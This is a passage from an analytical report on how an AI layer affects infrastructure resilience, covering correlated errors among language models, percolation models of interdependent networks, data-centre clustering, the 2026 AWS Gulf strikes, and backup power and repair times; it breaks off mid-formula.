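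Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli, both NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when software must almost never fail, no experiment can run long enough to show that joint failures are as rare as independence implies. They also thought the other arguments for independence were too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

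*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the test by giving Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently.

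Many of the agents made the same geometric mistake. The task was to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but their programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. 121 pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those pairs the two programs came from different agents.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three, and Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence for the method. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures each, not far above the average for the vote. Voting removed isolated mistakes but left most of the shared ones.

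Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. They calculated how much voting among programs would improve reliability if failures were independent, then measured what fraction of that gain voting achieved. The fraction was 0.43 for groups of three programs and 0.44 for groups of five. When one model wrote all the programs in a group, the fractions fell to 0.27 and 0.24. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

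Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. This is worrying for infrastructure because a crisis is likely to give every version unusual inputs at the same time.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models on the 71-model leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the 349-model leaderboard, which offered more options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

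Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If that pattern continues, an AI layer made of the best available models will have fewer errors, but its models will have a larger share of their errors in common.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which twenty firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas independent random rankings would exclude about 0.3 per cent. Some of those applicants may have been poorly qualified, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap. But the simulation shows why having twenty suppliers may not give a customer that many independent chances of service.

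Newer tests in specialised fields also found that models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. In *ClinEdge* (2026), most of the seven clinical AI systems tested chose the same wrong option in 9 of 11 multiple-choice cases. These were edge cases on which AI systems fail, so the result is a poor guide to how often shared errors occur in routine work.

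The measured correlation can depend on who marks the answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from six laboratories on 41 questions. With the original marking, the average correlation between laboratories was 0.43, and of the questions that at least one model got wrong, the share that a majority got wrong was 47 per cent. A provisional re-marking lowered these figures to 0.21 and 14 per cent. A mistake in the answer key can make several models appear to share an error when they all answered correctly.

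That two models come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that they will fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes the correlation between models' failures to overlapping training data, shared base models and common tests, and recommends measuring it again whenever a model changes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) offer a way to look for more independent pairs of models without access to their weights. They compressed the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts to see how much structure each pair shared.

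Tieman and Markou found that, across 38 models and ten unrelated benchmarks, pairs whose answers had less structure in common also shared fewer errors. Their index of correlated failure, where zero means chance, averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing dissimilar models might therefore roughly halve the correlation in errors beyond chance, but they have not tested whether an ensemble chosen this way performs better.

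*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that diversity cannot remove a common-mode failure when every participant uses the same faulty evidence. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite catalogue case in which two checks, written in different programming languages, agreed on seven published counts, three of which were wrong. Both checks had imported the same misreading of the source's status codes. In an AI layer, even very different models could fail together if they shared a faulty weather feed or map of the grid.

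### How many versions the hub really has

Correlation reduces the number of versions that count. If c versions have equal error rates, and the errors of any two have correlation φ, their average error varies as much as that of

c_eff = c / (1 + (c − 1)φ)

independent versions. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula by adding up variances. Each version contributes its own variance, and each pair adds a covariance proportional to φ. At φ = 0 the effective number is c, and at φ = 1 it is 1. As *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out, it also has a ceiling as long as the correlation stays positive. However many versions there are, it can't exceed 1/φ.

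Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related on 1,000 items, each of which 100 people had already labelled. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the figure above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was correct 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model and about 94 per cent predicted for independent voters.

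Many of these items had divided the human annotators, so an "error" sometimes meant agreeing with a minority of them. But Kohli estimated that shared difficulty explained only about 7 per cent of the shortfall, and found similar effective numbers on three other datasets. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found a lower effective number on a practical task: five models with a correlation of about 0.52 were equivalent to roughly 1.6 independent ones.

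A vote among correlated models also has a minimum error rate. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) treats each model as failing when a hidden score falls below a cut-off, and allows these scores to be correlated across models. If each model is right 90 per cent of the time and the scores have a correlation of 0.4, the paper's formula gives the vote an error rate of about 2 per cent even with infinitely many models. If the models were independent, the error rate would fall to zero as more were added.

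Voting protects against wrong answers, but outages in the hub model depend on the chance that several versions stop together. If two versions each fail with probability x and their failures have correlation φ, both fail with probability x² + φx(1 − x). At x = 0.01, this is 0.01 per cent for independent versions and about 0.41 per cent at φ = 0.4, roughly forty times as much.

The next table combines this with the fully coupled five-network star. Each version again has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year. In the last column, 40 per cent of those failures come from a cause that stops all versions (β = 0.4), which gives a correlation close to the one Kohli measured.

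| Versions in the hub | Failed versions needed for collapse | Yearly chance of collapse, independent versions | Yearly chance of collapse, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 1 | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.10% | 0.44% |
| 9 | 3 | 0.008% | 0.40% |

Five independent versions reduce the risk tenfold, but five correlated ones only about halve it. Going from five to nine correlated versions barely reduces the risk further, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause.

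The value of β is the weakest part of this calculation. The experiments measured correlations between wrong answers, often on questions that the models got wrong a third of the time, and outages may be less correlated. Two companies seldom release a bad update on the same day, so those failures could be nearly independent. The measured correlations are more relevant to shared flaws, such as a rare grid condition that every model misreads or a malicious input that works on all of them.

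### The case for uniformity

Running one version everywhere has advantages. When someone finds a flaw, one team writes one patch and every site can install it the same day. With five versions, engineers have to check each for the flaw, and part of the hub can stay exposed until the slowest vendor issues its patch. Each version also needs its own connections to substations, banks and ports, any of which can contain faults. Having five versions also gives more options to an attacker who needs to break only one.

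A single good model may also outperform a mixture. In the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, groups of five programs from one model were fully correct 94 per cent of the time, against 91 per cent for mixed groups, probably because the stronger models produced more of the programs that passed the initial screening. However, voting improved the single-model groups less. Knight and Leveson noted that even in hardware, redundancy can lower overall reliability by adding components that can fail.

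The choice between one version and several depends partly on how tightly the outer networks are coupled to the hub. If q is low, losing the whole hub is damaging but survivable, and the faster patching that comes with one version may be worth more than diversity. In a tightly coupled star, several versions are worth running only if p stays above the threshold when one of them fails. An operator who can't afford enough versions to ensure that would do better to run one and spend the money on fallbacks in the outer networks.

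Staged updates offer some of the benefits of both. If an operator installs each update on 5 per cent of the hub first and waits before continuing, a bad update whose fault appears during the wait lowers p only to 0.95. Most of the time the hub still runs one version, with one set of interfaces. However, staging can't protect against a flaw present in every copy from the start, and waiting between stages delays urgent security patches.

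## Spatial models and the clustering of data centres

A bad update can reach identical copies of an AI anywhere, but a flood or a missile damages whatever is in one place. Most of the earlier thresholds come from random graphs, which can't represent local damage because their nodes have no positions and any node can link to any other. Power lines and most cables connect nearby sites, so physicists model these networks as lattices, in which nodes sit at the crossings of a square grid and each one links to its four nearest neighbours.

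Short links make a network weaker. A random graph with four links per node keeps a giant component until it has lost 75 per cent of its nodes, but a square lattice loses its giant component after about 41 per cent (p_c = 0.593). Paths on a lattice can only get past a gap through the nodes around it, whereas a node's links in a random graph lead to all parts of the network, so a single working link is usually enough to keep the node connected.

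### Lattices joined by random dependency links

*The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* studied two square lattices in which a share q of the nodes each depend on a node in the other lattice, chosen at random from anywhere in it. The pairs are matched, and both lattices lose a random share 1 − p of their nodes at the start. Let x be the share of nodes that survive both the initial damage and the failure of their partners, and g(x) the chance that such a node is connected to the giant component. Then

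x = p(1 − q) + p²q g(x).

The first term covers autonomous nodes, which only have to survive the initial damage. The second covers dependent nodes, which must survive that damage and have a partner that also survives it and is connected. The share of nodes still working at the end is x times g(x).

The collapse is abrupt at any q above zero for two lattices, but only when q is above 0.5 for two random graphs with four links per node.

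The difference comes from the shape of g just above the threshold. In a random graph, g grows in proportion to x − p_c. In a lattice, it grows as (x − p_c) to the power 5/36, which rises almost vertically at first. Losing a few more nodes near the threshold therefore disconnects many others in a lattice. Even if only a small share of these have dependents, they cause enough failures in the other lattice to keep the cascade going. At q = 0.5, the lattices collapse while about half of their nodes still work, but the random graphs shrink smoothly to nothing.

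A collapse can be abrupt without coming early. An approximate solution of the equation for q = 0.1 puts the threshold near 0.63, compared with 0.593 for uncoupled lattices and 0.826 for fully coupled ones. Roughly 40 per cent of the nodes still work just before the collapse. So at today's estimated values of q, a lattice-like infrastructure could withstand almost as much damage as it could without AI, but its operators would have less warning before it failed.

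In the paper's star of lattices, the outer lattices collapse together with the hub if there are few of them. If there are many, the hub fails early enough for them to survive, though they shrink sharply. After the hub fails, each outer lattice has a threshold of 0.593/(1 − q). An otherwise undamaged lattice therefore survives the loss of the hub only if q is below about 0.41, about half the limit of 0.8 for a random graph with five links per node. The earlier estimates for power controllers that need a vendor's cloud reach 0.5 if fallbacks lapse, which would be too high for a grid that behaved like a lattice.

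### The length of a dependency link

In that model, a dependency link can be as long as the lattice is wide. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Lattice Networks* (Li, Bashan and colleagues, 2012) limits this length to r lattice units, where one unit is the distance between neighbouring nodes. Every node has a partner in the other lattice, and the random damage hits only one of the two lattices.

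At r = 0, each node depends on the node at the same position in the other lattice. The two lattices then break up in the same way, so no damage passes back to the first, and the threshold stays at 0.593. As r grows, the threshold rises steadily to 0.738 at about eight units, then falls slowly to 0.683 when link length is unlimited. The collapse is continuous below about eight units and abrupt above. The system is most fragile at about eight units, where it can lose only 26 per cent of one lattice's nodes before collapsing, compared with 32 per cent when dependencies are completely random.

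The middle range of link lengths is so fragile because random damage always thins out some areas more than others, and the resulting gaps can spread. When an area about r units wide falls apart, its partners lie in roughly the same part of the other lattice, so the failures return to the edge of the original gap and widen it. Li and colleagues compare this to a bubble that forms and then expands through the whole system. Much longer links would spread the same failures thinly over the entire lattice.

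To study how such a gap advances, Li and colleagues removed a strip along one side of a lattice. Nodes in the other lattice at the very edge of the gap lost half of their supports, because half of the area that could contain those supports was gone. When r was above about 38 units, the band of weakened nodes was so wide that the gap spread through a lattice with no other damage.

### A hole that spreads

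Berezin, Bashan and colleagues (2013), in *Spatially localized attacks on interdependent networks*, examined damage that begins in one place. They first thinned out two fully coupled lattices to lower the average number of links per node from four, since power grids typically have about three. Then, in one lattice, they removed every node within a certain radius.

The outcome depended on the average degree and on r. In some systems a hole of any size stayed about the same size, and others collapsed without any hole. A wide range of systems in between stayed intact until a hole larger than a critical radius was made, which then grew until nothing was left. Berezin and colleagues compare these intermediate systems to supercooled water, which stays liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it.

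The critical radius did not depend on the size of the system, so a hole of that radius can cause a very large system to collapse while removing only a tiny share of its nodes. Random failures have to remove a fixed share of the nodes to cause a collapse, so a system with ten times as many nodes can absorb ten times as many of them.

Berezin and colleagues explain that the hole spreads because the loss of supports is greatest at its edge, falling to zero at a distance r from it. Wherever this loss leaves less than 59 per cent of the nodes, the lattice breaks into separate clusters. The hole grows if the broken band is wide enough for whole clusters to detach. Their calculation closely matched the simulations. It also explains why the effect disappears when r is very small, because the damage stays in place, and when r is very large, because the damage spreads out evenly.

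Other spatial models have the same weakness. *Nucleation phenomena and extreme vulnerability of spatial k-core systems* (2023) found a critical hole of fixed size in networks whose nodes fail when they have too few working neighbours. *Spreading of localized attacks on spatial multiplex networks with a community structure* (2019) found that, in the range where a hole can spread, networks with the same total number of links were more vulnerable when more of those links ran between communities rather than within them. But the evidence is theoretical, and *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin, 2023), a review, describes the middle range of dependency lengths as still unexplored in physical experiments.

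These results for two lattices also assume that every node depends on the other network. If only a share q does, the density of nodes at a straight edge falls to p(1 − q/2) instead of p/2. In an otherwise intact lattice, the density stays above 0.593 until q reaches about 0.8, although later steps of the cascade would lower that value of q somewhat. With q at 0.1, a hole would have almost no chance of spreading this way.

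### Where AI dependencies fall

Applying these results to an AI layer requires giving the lattice unit a physical length. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 10 kilometres, the distance between neighbouring substations. The table uses Li and colleagues' thresholds for full coupling.

| Dependency | Length in lattice units | Range | Threshold | Effect of local damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre on a nearby substation | 0–2 | Short | 0.59–0.63 | Stays close to where it began |
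| Substation on AI at the same site | 0 | Short | 0.59 | Stays where it began |
| Substation on a data centre 100–300 km away | 10–30 | Middle | Between 0.74 and 0.68 | Can grow into a spreading hole |
| Substation on a data centre across the continent | Over 100 | Long | About 0.68 | Scatters over the whole system |

Moving AI closer to the equipment it controls does not help at every distance. A utility that switched from a data centre 2,000 kilometres away to one 150 kilometres away would move from the long range into the middle range, where local damage is most dangerous. It would have to run the AI at or very near the substation to gain protection.

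Even that protection is weaker than the r = 0 figure suggests. Li and colleagues used identical lattices, whereas a power grid and a fibre network are laid out differently. *Spreading of localized attacks in spatial multiplex networks* (2017) studied networks whose nodes coincide or depend on close neighbours, and whose connectivity links have a limited typical length. Local damage could still spread through the whole system. Two nodes that share a site can have neighbours in different directions, so failures in one network cut off nodes that the other still depends on.

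An AI layer served from distant data centres also combines short and long dependencies, which none of these models does. A data centre takes power from nearby substations but may control equipment hundreds of kilometres away. If a storm brings down part of the grid, the data centres in that area fail, and so do the substations that rely on them, wherever they are. A local event then causes losses across the whole system, without the damage spreading outward as a growing hole. The size of the loss depends on how much of the hub was in the storm's path.

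Real grids also differ from lattices in that they include long transmission lines that bypass damaged areas, and some substations have many more links than others. Li and colleagues argue that the basic behaviour near the threshold does not depend on the exact layout, as long as links have a limited typical length. But the values of 8 and 38 units probably would change with the layout, so the distances in the table are only a rough guide. In a small grid, the middle and long ranges would merge. A square grid of 1,000 substations, for example, would be only about 32 units wide, so links of 30 units would reach almost anywhere in it.

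### Where the data centres are

A hole of fixed size removes almost none of a large lattice because the nodes are evenly spaced. Data centres, however, tend to cluster, which creates challenges for local grids (International Energy Agency [IEA], 2026).

The best available figures cover hyperscale data centres, the very large sites that the biggest cloud and internet companies run. According to Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026), twenty markets, each a state or a metropolitan area, held 60 per cent of the world's hyperscale capacity in August 2026, and the next twenty held another 19 per cent. *20 Markets Hold 60% Of Hyperscale Data Center Capacity* (Oladimeji, 2026) puts the two largest shares at 11 per cent for Northern Virginia and 6 per cent for Beijing.

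The largest clusters are losing share as the industry grows. According to GlobeSt's *Where the Hyperscale Data Centers Are* (2024), Northern Virginia had 15 per cent of the total in 2024 and Beijing had 7 per cent, although the top twenty markets together had 62 per cent, almost the same as now. Synergy Research Group's *U.S. Hyperscale Investment Shifts Decisively Inland* (2026) reports that Texas and the Midwest had 33 per cent of US hyperscale capacity at the end of 2025 but account for 53 per cent of planned new capacity. Northern Virginia will remain the largest single cluster.

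If an AI layer were spread in the same way, losing all of Northern Virginia would leave p at 0.89. The fully coupled star with four outer networks would survive this loss with five links per node, where its threshold is 0.76. It would not survive with four links per node, where the threshold is about 0.955.

A national AI layer would be more exposed than a global one. TechInsights' *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* puts the US share of world hyperscale capacity at 55 per cent, so Northern Virginia has about a fifth of the US total. Losing it would reduce p to 0.80 for a purely American hub, not far above the threshold of 0.76. With the 2024 share, the loss would have removed more than a quarter of the hub, and the star would have collapsed.

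These calculations assume that a whole cluster can fail at once. Northern Virginia has many buildings and several power connections, so no single fire could destroy them all. A shared power problem is more plausible, since many of its data centres disconnected from the grid together during a disturbance in 2024. The shares are also an imperfect measure of an AI layer, because they cover all kinds of computing and because hyperscale sites have only 44 per cent of total data-centre capacity, according to TechInsights' *The World's Total Data Center Capacity is Shifting Rapidly to Hyperscale Operators*.

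Ownership is even more concentrated than location. TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20 biggest* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control 57 per cent of hyperscale capacity. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, divides its data centres into 39 regions. Each region has at least three availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres meant to back each other up. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that a region's zones all lie within 100 kilometres of each other. This keeps delays short, but a war or a large flood can reach all of them.

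### The strikes on AWS in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, a strike started a fire in one of the three AWS zones in the United Arab Emirates. Firefighters cut power to the site, including its generators, according to Cyber Security News' *AWS Middle East (UAE) Region Hit by Drone Strikes, 109 Services Disrupted*. Drones directly hit two AWS sites in the country, and another landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. According to The Stack, this was apparently the first physical attack on a hyperscale data centre.

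The attack disabled or slowed more than 109 AWS services in the Emirates region alone. Customers build their own systems from these services, which include computing, storage and databases. Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, which reproduces AWS's status messages, shows that two of the region's three zones were badly impaired. The third still worked at first, but some of its services were disrupted because they depended on the other two. By September, AWS was listing all three zones as affected.

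Several sectors had trouble at the same time. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, lists three major banks, two payment platforms and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app, among those affected. However, The National, in *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026), cautioned that it was unclear whether damage at AWS had directly caused the banks' outages, which were temporary and intermittent.

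Some customers recovered quickly. Careem was fully operational by 3 March, and the payment platform Hubpay restored its core functions, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE*. The data centres themselves did not recover, and in September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the Emirates zones or only in Bahrain. It said the damage in Bahrain had "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

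Three zones close together are therefore poor substitutes for three independent supports. They protect against a fire or a failed cooling system, but in this war they failed together. The disruption still stayed local, which Chan contrasts with earlier software faults at AWS that caused outages around the world. A bank whose app stops working does not damage a data centre, so the failures had no obvious way to return to the hub and spread further. The strikes are consistent with the one-way model, but they did not test what would have happened if the power grid had also depended on those data centres.

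### Moving the work elsewhere

Percolation models keep each dependency link fixed, whereas a cloud customer can often switch to another region. When the first zone in AWS's Bahrain region failed in March, AWS advised customers to leave the region. Most had left before the second zone failed in April and the whole region became unavailable.

MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), an incident notice from a database company, reported that workloads still in Bahrain could not move to another region or use backup and restore. A second region is therefore useful only if the customer has already copied its data there, or if the first region fails slowly enough to allow a move. An AI layer that controlled equipment in real time might have seconds, rather than weeks, to make such a move.

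The law can also keep organisations dependent on data centres in one country. Some banks, hospitals and government agencies must keep their data within national borders, and Christian reports that such customers in the Gulf could not legally move to a working region abroad. Running the AI domestically would not have protected them, because the only data centres they were allowed to use were in the area under attack.

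Moving work to other sites also requires spare capacity. If a share s of the hub fails, the remaining sites can take over all the work only if the hub was using no more than 1 − s of its capacity beforehand. For the loss of Northern Virginia, the limit is 89 per cent of capacity for a global hub and about 80 per cent for one entirely in the United States. The Gulf was an easier case because neither the Emirates nor Bahrain is among the twenty largest markets, so other regions had relatively little work to absorb.

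AI services may be harder to move to another region than ordinary cloud services. Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes the head of a company that works with AWS, who says capacity for running AI models is already scarce. This is one executive's view, but AI services often need specialised chips, so idle ordinary servers elsewhere would not necessarily help. An operator could reserve AI capacity in a distant region, but it would then be paying for expensive chips that do little in normal times. It could also decide in advance which work to drop first, such as a chatbot before a grid controller.

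## Batteries, backup power and time to repair

Batteries and generators can keep a data centre running for a limited time after it loses external power. Gao and colleagues found that the length of that time does not change the final state in the percolation models, because the models do not include repairs.

In the first example, with its chains of eight data centres and eight substations, the loss of data centre 2 eventually made every node fail. Giving each data centre an eight-hour battery would, alone, only delay the failures. Data centre 5 would run for eight hours after losing its substation, and data centres 6, 7 and 8 would last sixteen hours. But if technicians took manual control of substation 2 within eight hours, substation 5 would regain its connection to the grid and data centre 5 would keep its power. Six data centres and seven substations would then keep working.

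### Grace periods and effective coupling

Let G be the grace period and T the mean time it takes to restore a lost support. Suppose that repair times follow an exponential distribution, in which a repair is equally likely to finish in the next hour however long it has already taken. The chance that a repair takes longer than G is then e^(−G/T). Only these long repairs make the dependent node fail, so the effective coupling is

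q_eff = q e^(−G/T).

With eight-hour batteries and a mean repair time of four hours, about 14 per cent of lost supports cause a failure, so a coupling of 0.8 falls to about 0.11. If repairs take 24 hours on average, the coupling falls only to about 0.57. The table gives illustrative figures for the star with four outer networks and five links per node, assuming every dependency has an eight-hour buffer.

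| Mean repair time | Share of lost supports that cause a failure | Effective coupling when q = 0.8 | p_c for the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| No buffer | 100% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 hours | 14% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 8 hours | 37% | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 24 hours | 72% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 72 hours | 89% | 0.72 | 0.50 |

Even a weak buffer noticeably lowers the threshold, because this star network becomes fragile only when coupling is strong. A sparser system would benefit less because it can be fragile even at half coupling.

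Battery life also varies. *Multiple Tipping Points and Optimal Repairing in Interacting Networks* (2015) assumes that a node without its partner fails at a constant rate and recovers after a set time, which amounts to giving it a battery with a random life. If battery lives varied in this way around an average of eight hours, and repair times were exponentially distributed with an average of four hours, a third of lost supports would cause a failure. The effective coupling would be 0.27, compared with 0.11 if every battery lasted exactly eight hours.

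### How long backup lasts

Data centres have two stages of backup, batteries and then generators. *SPARC* (Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Europe's internet exchanges depend on the power grid, reports that batteries carry the load for five to fifteen minutes while the generators start. The Uptime Institute, whose standard many data centres follow, requires enough fuel on site for twelve hours at every tier. Higher tiers add spare equipment rather than fuel. The longest reserve that *SPARC* cites is 48 hours, at one hyperscale operator.

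The British regulator Ofcom revised its guidance for telephone and broadband networks in June 2026. Comms Council UK (2026) reports that Ofcom considers about four hours of backup power good practice for newly installed street cabinets, the roadside boxes that connect homes to the network. Larger sites that combine traffic from many customers should have permanent generators that staff can refuel. Core sites should withstand at least five days without power, which matches the standard for restoring Britain's grid. Older cabinets may fall short of four hours, since ISPreview reported that Ofcom's 2024 guidance included concerns about the cost of upgrading them.

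The guidance does not specify how many hours of backup power mobile masts need, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. Ofcom's *Consultation Resilience guidance and mobile RAN power back up* found that operators differed in how many masts had batteries and how long those batteries lasted. Dumfries and Galloway Council supported a four-hour minimum and cited data showing that 35 per cent of recorded British power cuts in 2022/23 lasted longer than an hour.

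Shreedhar and colleagues list eight major grid events, four of which left some customers without power for more than twelve hours. The next table compares the backup times with events from their list.

| Equipment | Backup | Longest of these blackouts it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre, batteries only | 5–15 minutes | None reliably |
| New street cabinet, British guidance | About 4 hours | Continental Europe, 2006 (under 2 hours) |
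| Data centre, minimum fuel | 12 hours | Portugal, 2025 (12 hours), but only just |
| Data centre, longest reserve cited | 48 hours | Italy, 2003 (18 hours) |
| Core telecoms site, British guidance | 5 days | Texas, 2021 (up to 4 days) |

A service lasts only as long as the part with the least backup. A card payment needs power at the shop, a working line and the bank's data centre. If the bank has fuel for 48 hours but the shop's line runs through a cabinet with a four-hour battery, the shop loses its connection after four hours. The same applies to a grid control room that reaches some substations over public lines.

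### How long repairs take

The exponential distribution makes batteries look better than they are. Ahmad and Dobson (2026) call it a convenient assumption in *Typical models of the distribution system restoration process*. They studied six to eleven years of records from four US electricity distributors and grouped outages that overlapped in time into events. For each event, they measured the time from the first repair to the last.

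These times had heavy tails, meaning very long repairs were much more common than an exponential distribution would predict. At one utility, the fitted tail implies that about a third of the events longer than six hours also exceeded 12 hours, and that 3.6 per cent exceeded 48. An exponential distribution with the same share above 12 hours would put only about 0.04 per cent above 48. Each duration runs until the last repair, and crews finish a disproportionate share of the work early, so most customers wait less than the full duration. But a battery has to cover the outage at its own site, which may be among the last that crews reach.

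The duration also grew more than proportionally with the number of outages in an event, although less steeply in the largest events. T is therefore longest when many nodes have lost their support, so effective coupling rises with the damage. Repairs can also be very slow in transmission grids. *How long is a resilience event in a transmission system?* (2022) found that a heavy-tailed distribution fitted restoration times well and could describe some extremely delayed final repairs.

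Knowing only the mean repair time can mislead a planner. Urgun simulated a test power system in which several generators shared a fuel supply (*Fast Reassessment of Prolonged Electricity Shortages under Shared Fuel Interruptions*, 2026). Two patterns of fuel interruption had the same frequency, mean length (39 hours) and expected hours of electricity shortage. In the first pattern, interruptions lasted 36 or 42 hours, and in the second they lasted 12, 36 or 144 hours. The expected time spent in shortages of at least 48 hours was 0.004 hours a year with the first pattern and 0.398 with the second, about a hundred times as much. A site with 48 hours of backup fuel would be far safer under the first pattern.

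Urgun also compared making interruptions half as frequent with making them half as long. Shortages lasting at least a day accounted for 0.27 hours a year when interruptions were shorter and 0.50 when they were less frequent, though less frequent interruptions did better in another case that Urgun constructed. In the formula for effective coupling, halving the repair time prevents more failures than halving the number of lost supports only if the grace period is longer than about 0.7 times the mean repair time. An operator with eight-hour batteries would therefore gain more from faster repairs if repairs take four hours, but more from preventing faults if they take 24.

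### Many sites that run out together

The formula also treats each lost support as a separate event with its own repair time, whereas in a regional blackout every site depends on the same grid repair. With eight-hour batteries and four-hour mean repairs, the effective coupling would then be zero in about 86 per cent of blackouts and the full 0.8 in the other 14 per cent, rather than 0.11 each time. The batteries make a collapse less likely, but once they run out the star is as fragile as it would be without them.

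In a simulation by Shreedhar and colleagues, internet exchanges lost service abruptly when backup fuel ran out. The researchers mapped 552 European buildings that house these exchanges, where networks pass traffic to each other, and linked each building to its nearest high-voltage substations. They then removed the most central 5 per cent of substations, which split the grid into islands. They counted each exchange once for every building it used, and in the harsher of two versions of the simulation, the buildings that lost grid power held 51.7 per cent of this total. When every building was given twelve hours of fuel, those that lost grid power stayed online for twelve hours and then all went offline.

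When buildings have different amounts of backup, the share disabled rises in several smaller steps as a blackout lengthens, rather than in one large jump. When half the buildings had only batteries, a two-hour blackout disabled about 26 per cent of the total. When a quarter had 48 hours of fuel and the rest had twelve, a sixteen-hour blackout disabled about 39 per cent.

The 2025 blackout in Spain lasted sixteen hours, so the simulation predicted that the thirteen exchanges located only in Spain would go offline. But eight operators kept their Iberian data centres running because they had more fuel or their local supply returned before the full grid did. The twelve-hour minimum is therefore pessimistic for individual sites. Traffic still fell by 33 to 70 per cent at four major exchanges, even though their buildings had power.

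Where extra backup is placed can matter as much as how much is added. Shreedhar and colleagues simulated an attacker who sees which substations have backup, then disables the ten most damaging ones for sixteen hours. Without any extra backup, exchanges lost service at 167 of their 1,392 locations. Backing up ten substations reduced this to 80 when they were chosen by the best simple ranking, and to 47 when an algorithm chose them as a group. Unlike extra fuel at a single building, backup at a substation protects every building it can feed.

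### Repairs that depend on other networks

After twelve hours, many generators need a fuel delivery, which depends on roads and communications. *Enhancing Resiliency of Integrated Space-Air-Ground-Sea Networks with Renewable Energies* (2024) reports that after the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye, generators at mobile masts could run for three to four hours, but bad weather and difficult ground often delayed their fuel. Up to half of the base stations were down, even on the second and third days for some operators.

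A blocked road does not cause a power cut, but it keeps the repair crew away. Danziger and Barabási call this kind of dependence recovery coupling. They recorded more than five million US power outages in 2019 and found that the number of repairs usually rose in proportion to the number of outages. After large storms, there were far fewer repairs than that proportion would predict.

A shortage of crews could explain the slowdown, but a general shortage should have slowed repairs everywhere, so the researchers compared places within the same storm. When Tropical Storm Imelda flooded parts of Texas, crews repaired more than 95 per cent of outages within ten hours in places over 30 kilometres from a flooded road. Within 5 kilometres of one, 40 per cent of outages lasted longer than that. Flooding may also have made the electrical damage near those roads worse, so the comparison doesn't completely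 isolate the effect of the roads, but it is much better evidence than a model alone.

The order of repairs affects how quickly crews restore service and how much they can restore. *Strengthening Infrastructure Resilience to Hurricanes by Modeling Transportation and Electric Power Network* (2024) simulated crews who could not use flooded roads. In the stronger of two storms, restoring power to all traffic lights took 408 hours when crews chose jobs by distance and 200 hours when they put traffic lights first. *Resilient Mobile Energy Storage Resources Based Distribution Network Restoration in Interdependent Power-Transportation-Information* (2024) found in a simulation that restoring communications and transport first allowed crews to restore more of the electricity supply.

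An AI layer that located faults and sent out crews would become another network that repairs depend on. If losing it raised the mean repair time from four hours to eight, the effective coupling in the earlier example would rise from 0.11 to 0.29, even if the batteries stayed the same.

Danziger and Barabási also modelled two networks that need each other for repairs. The repair rate in each is

r[1 − α(1 − y)],

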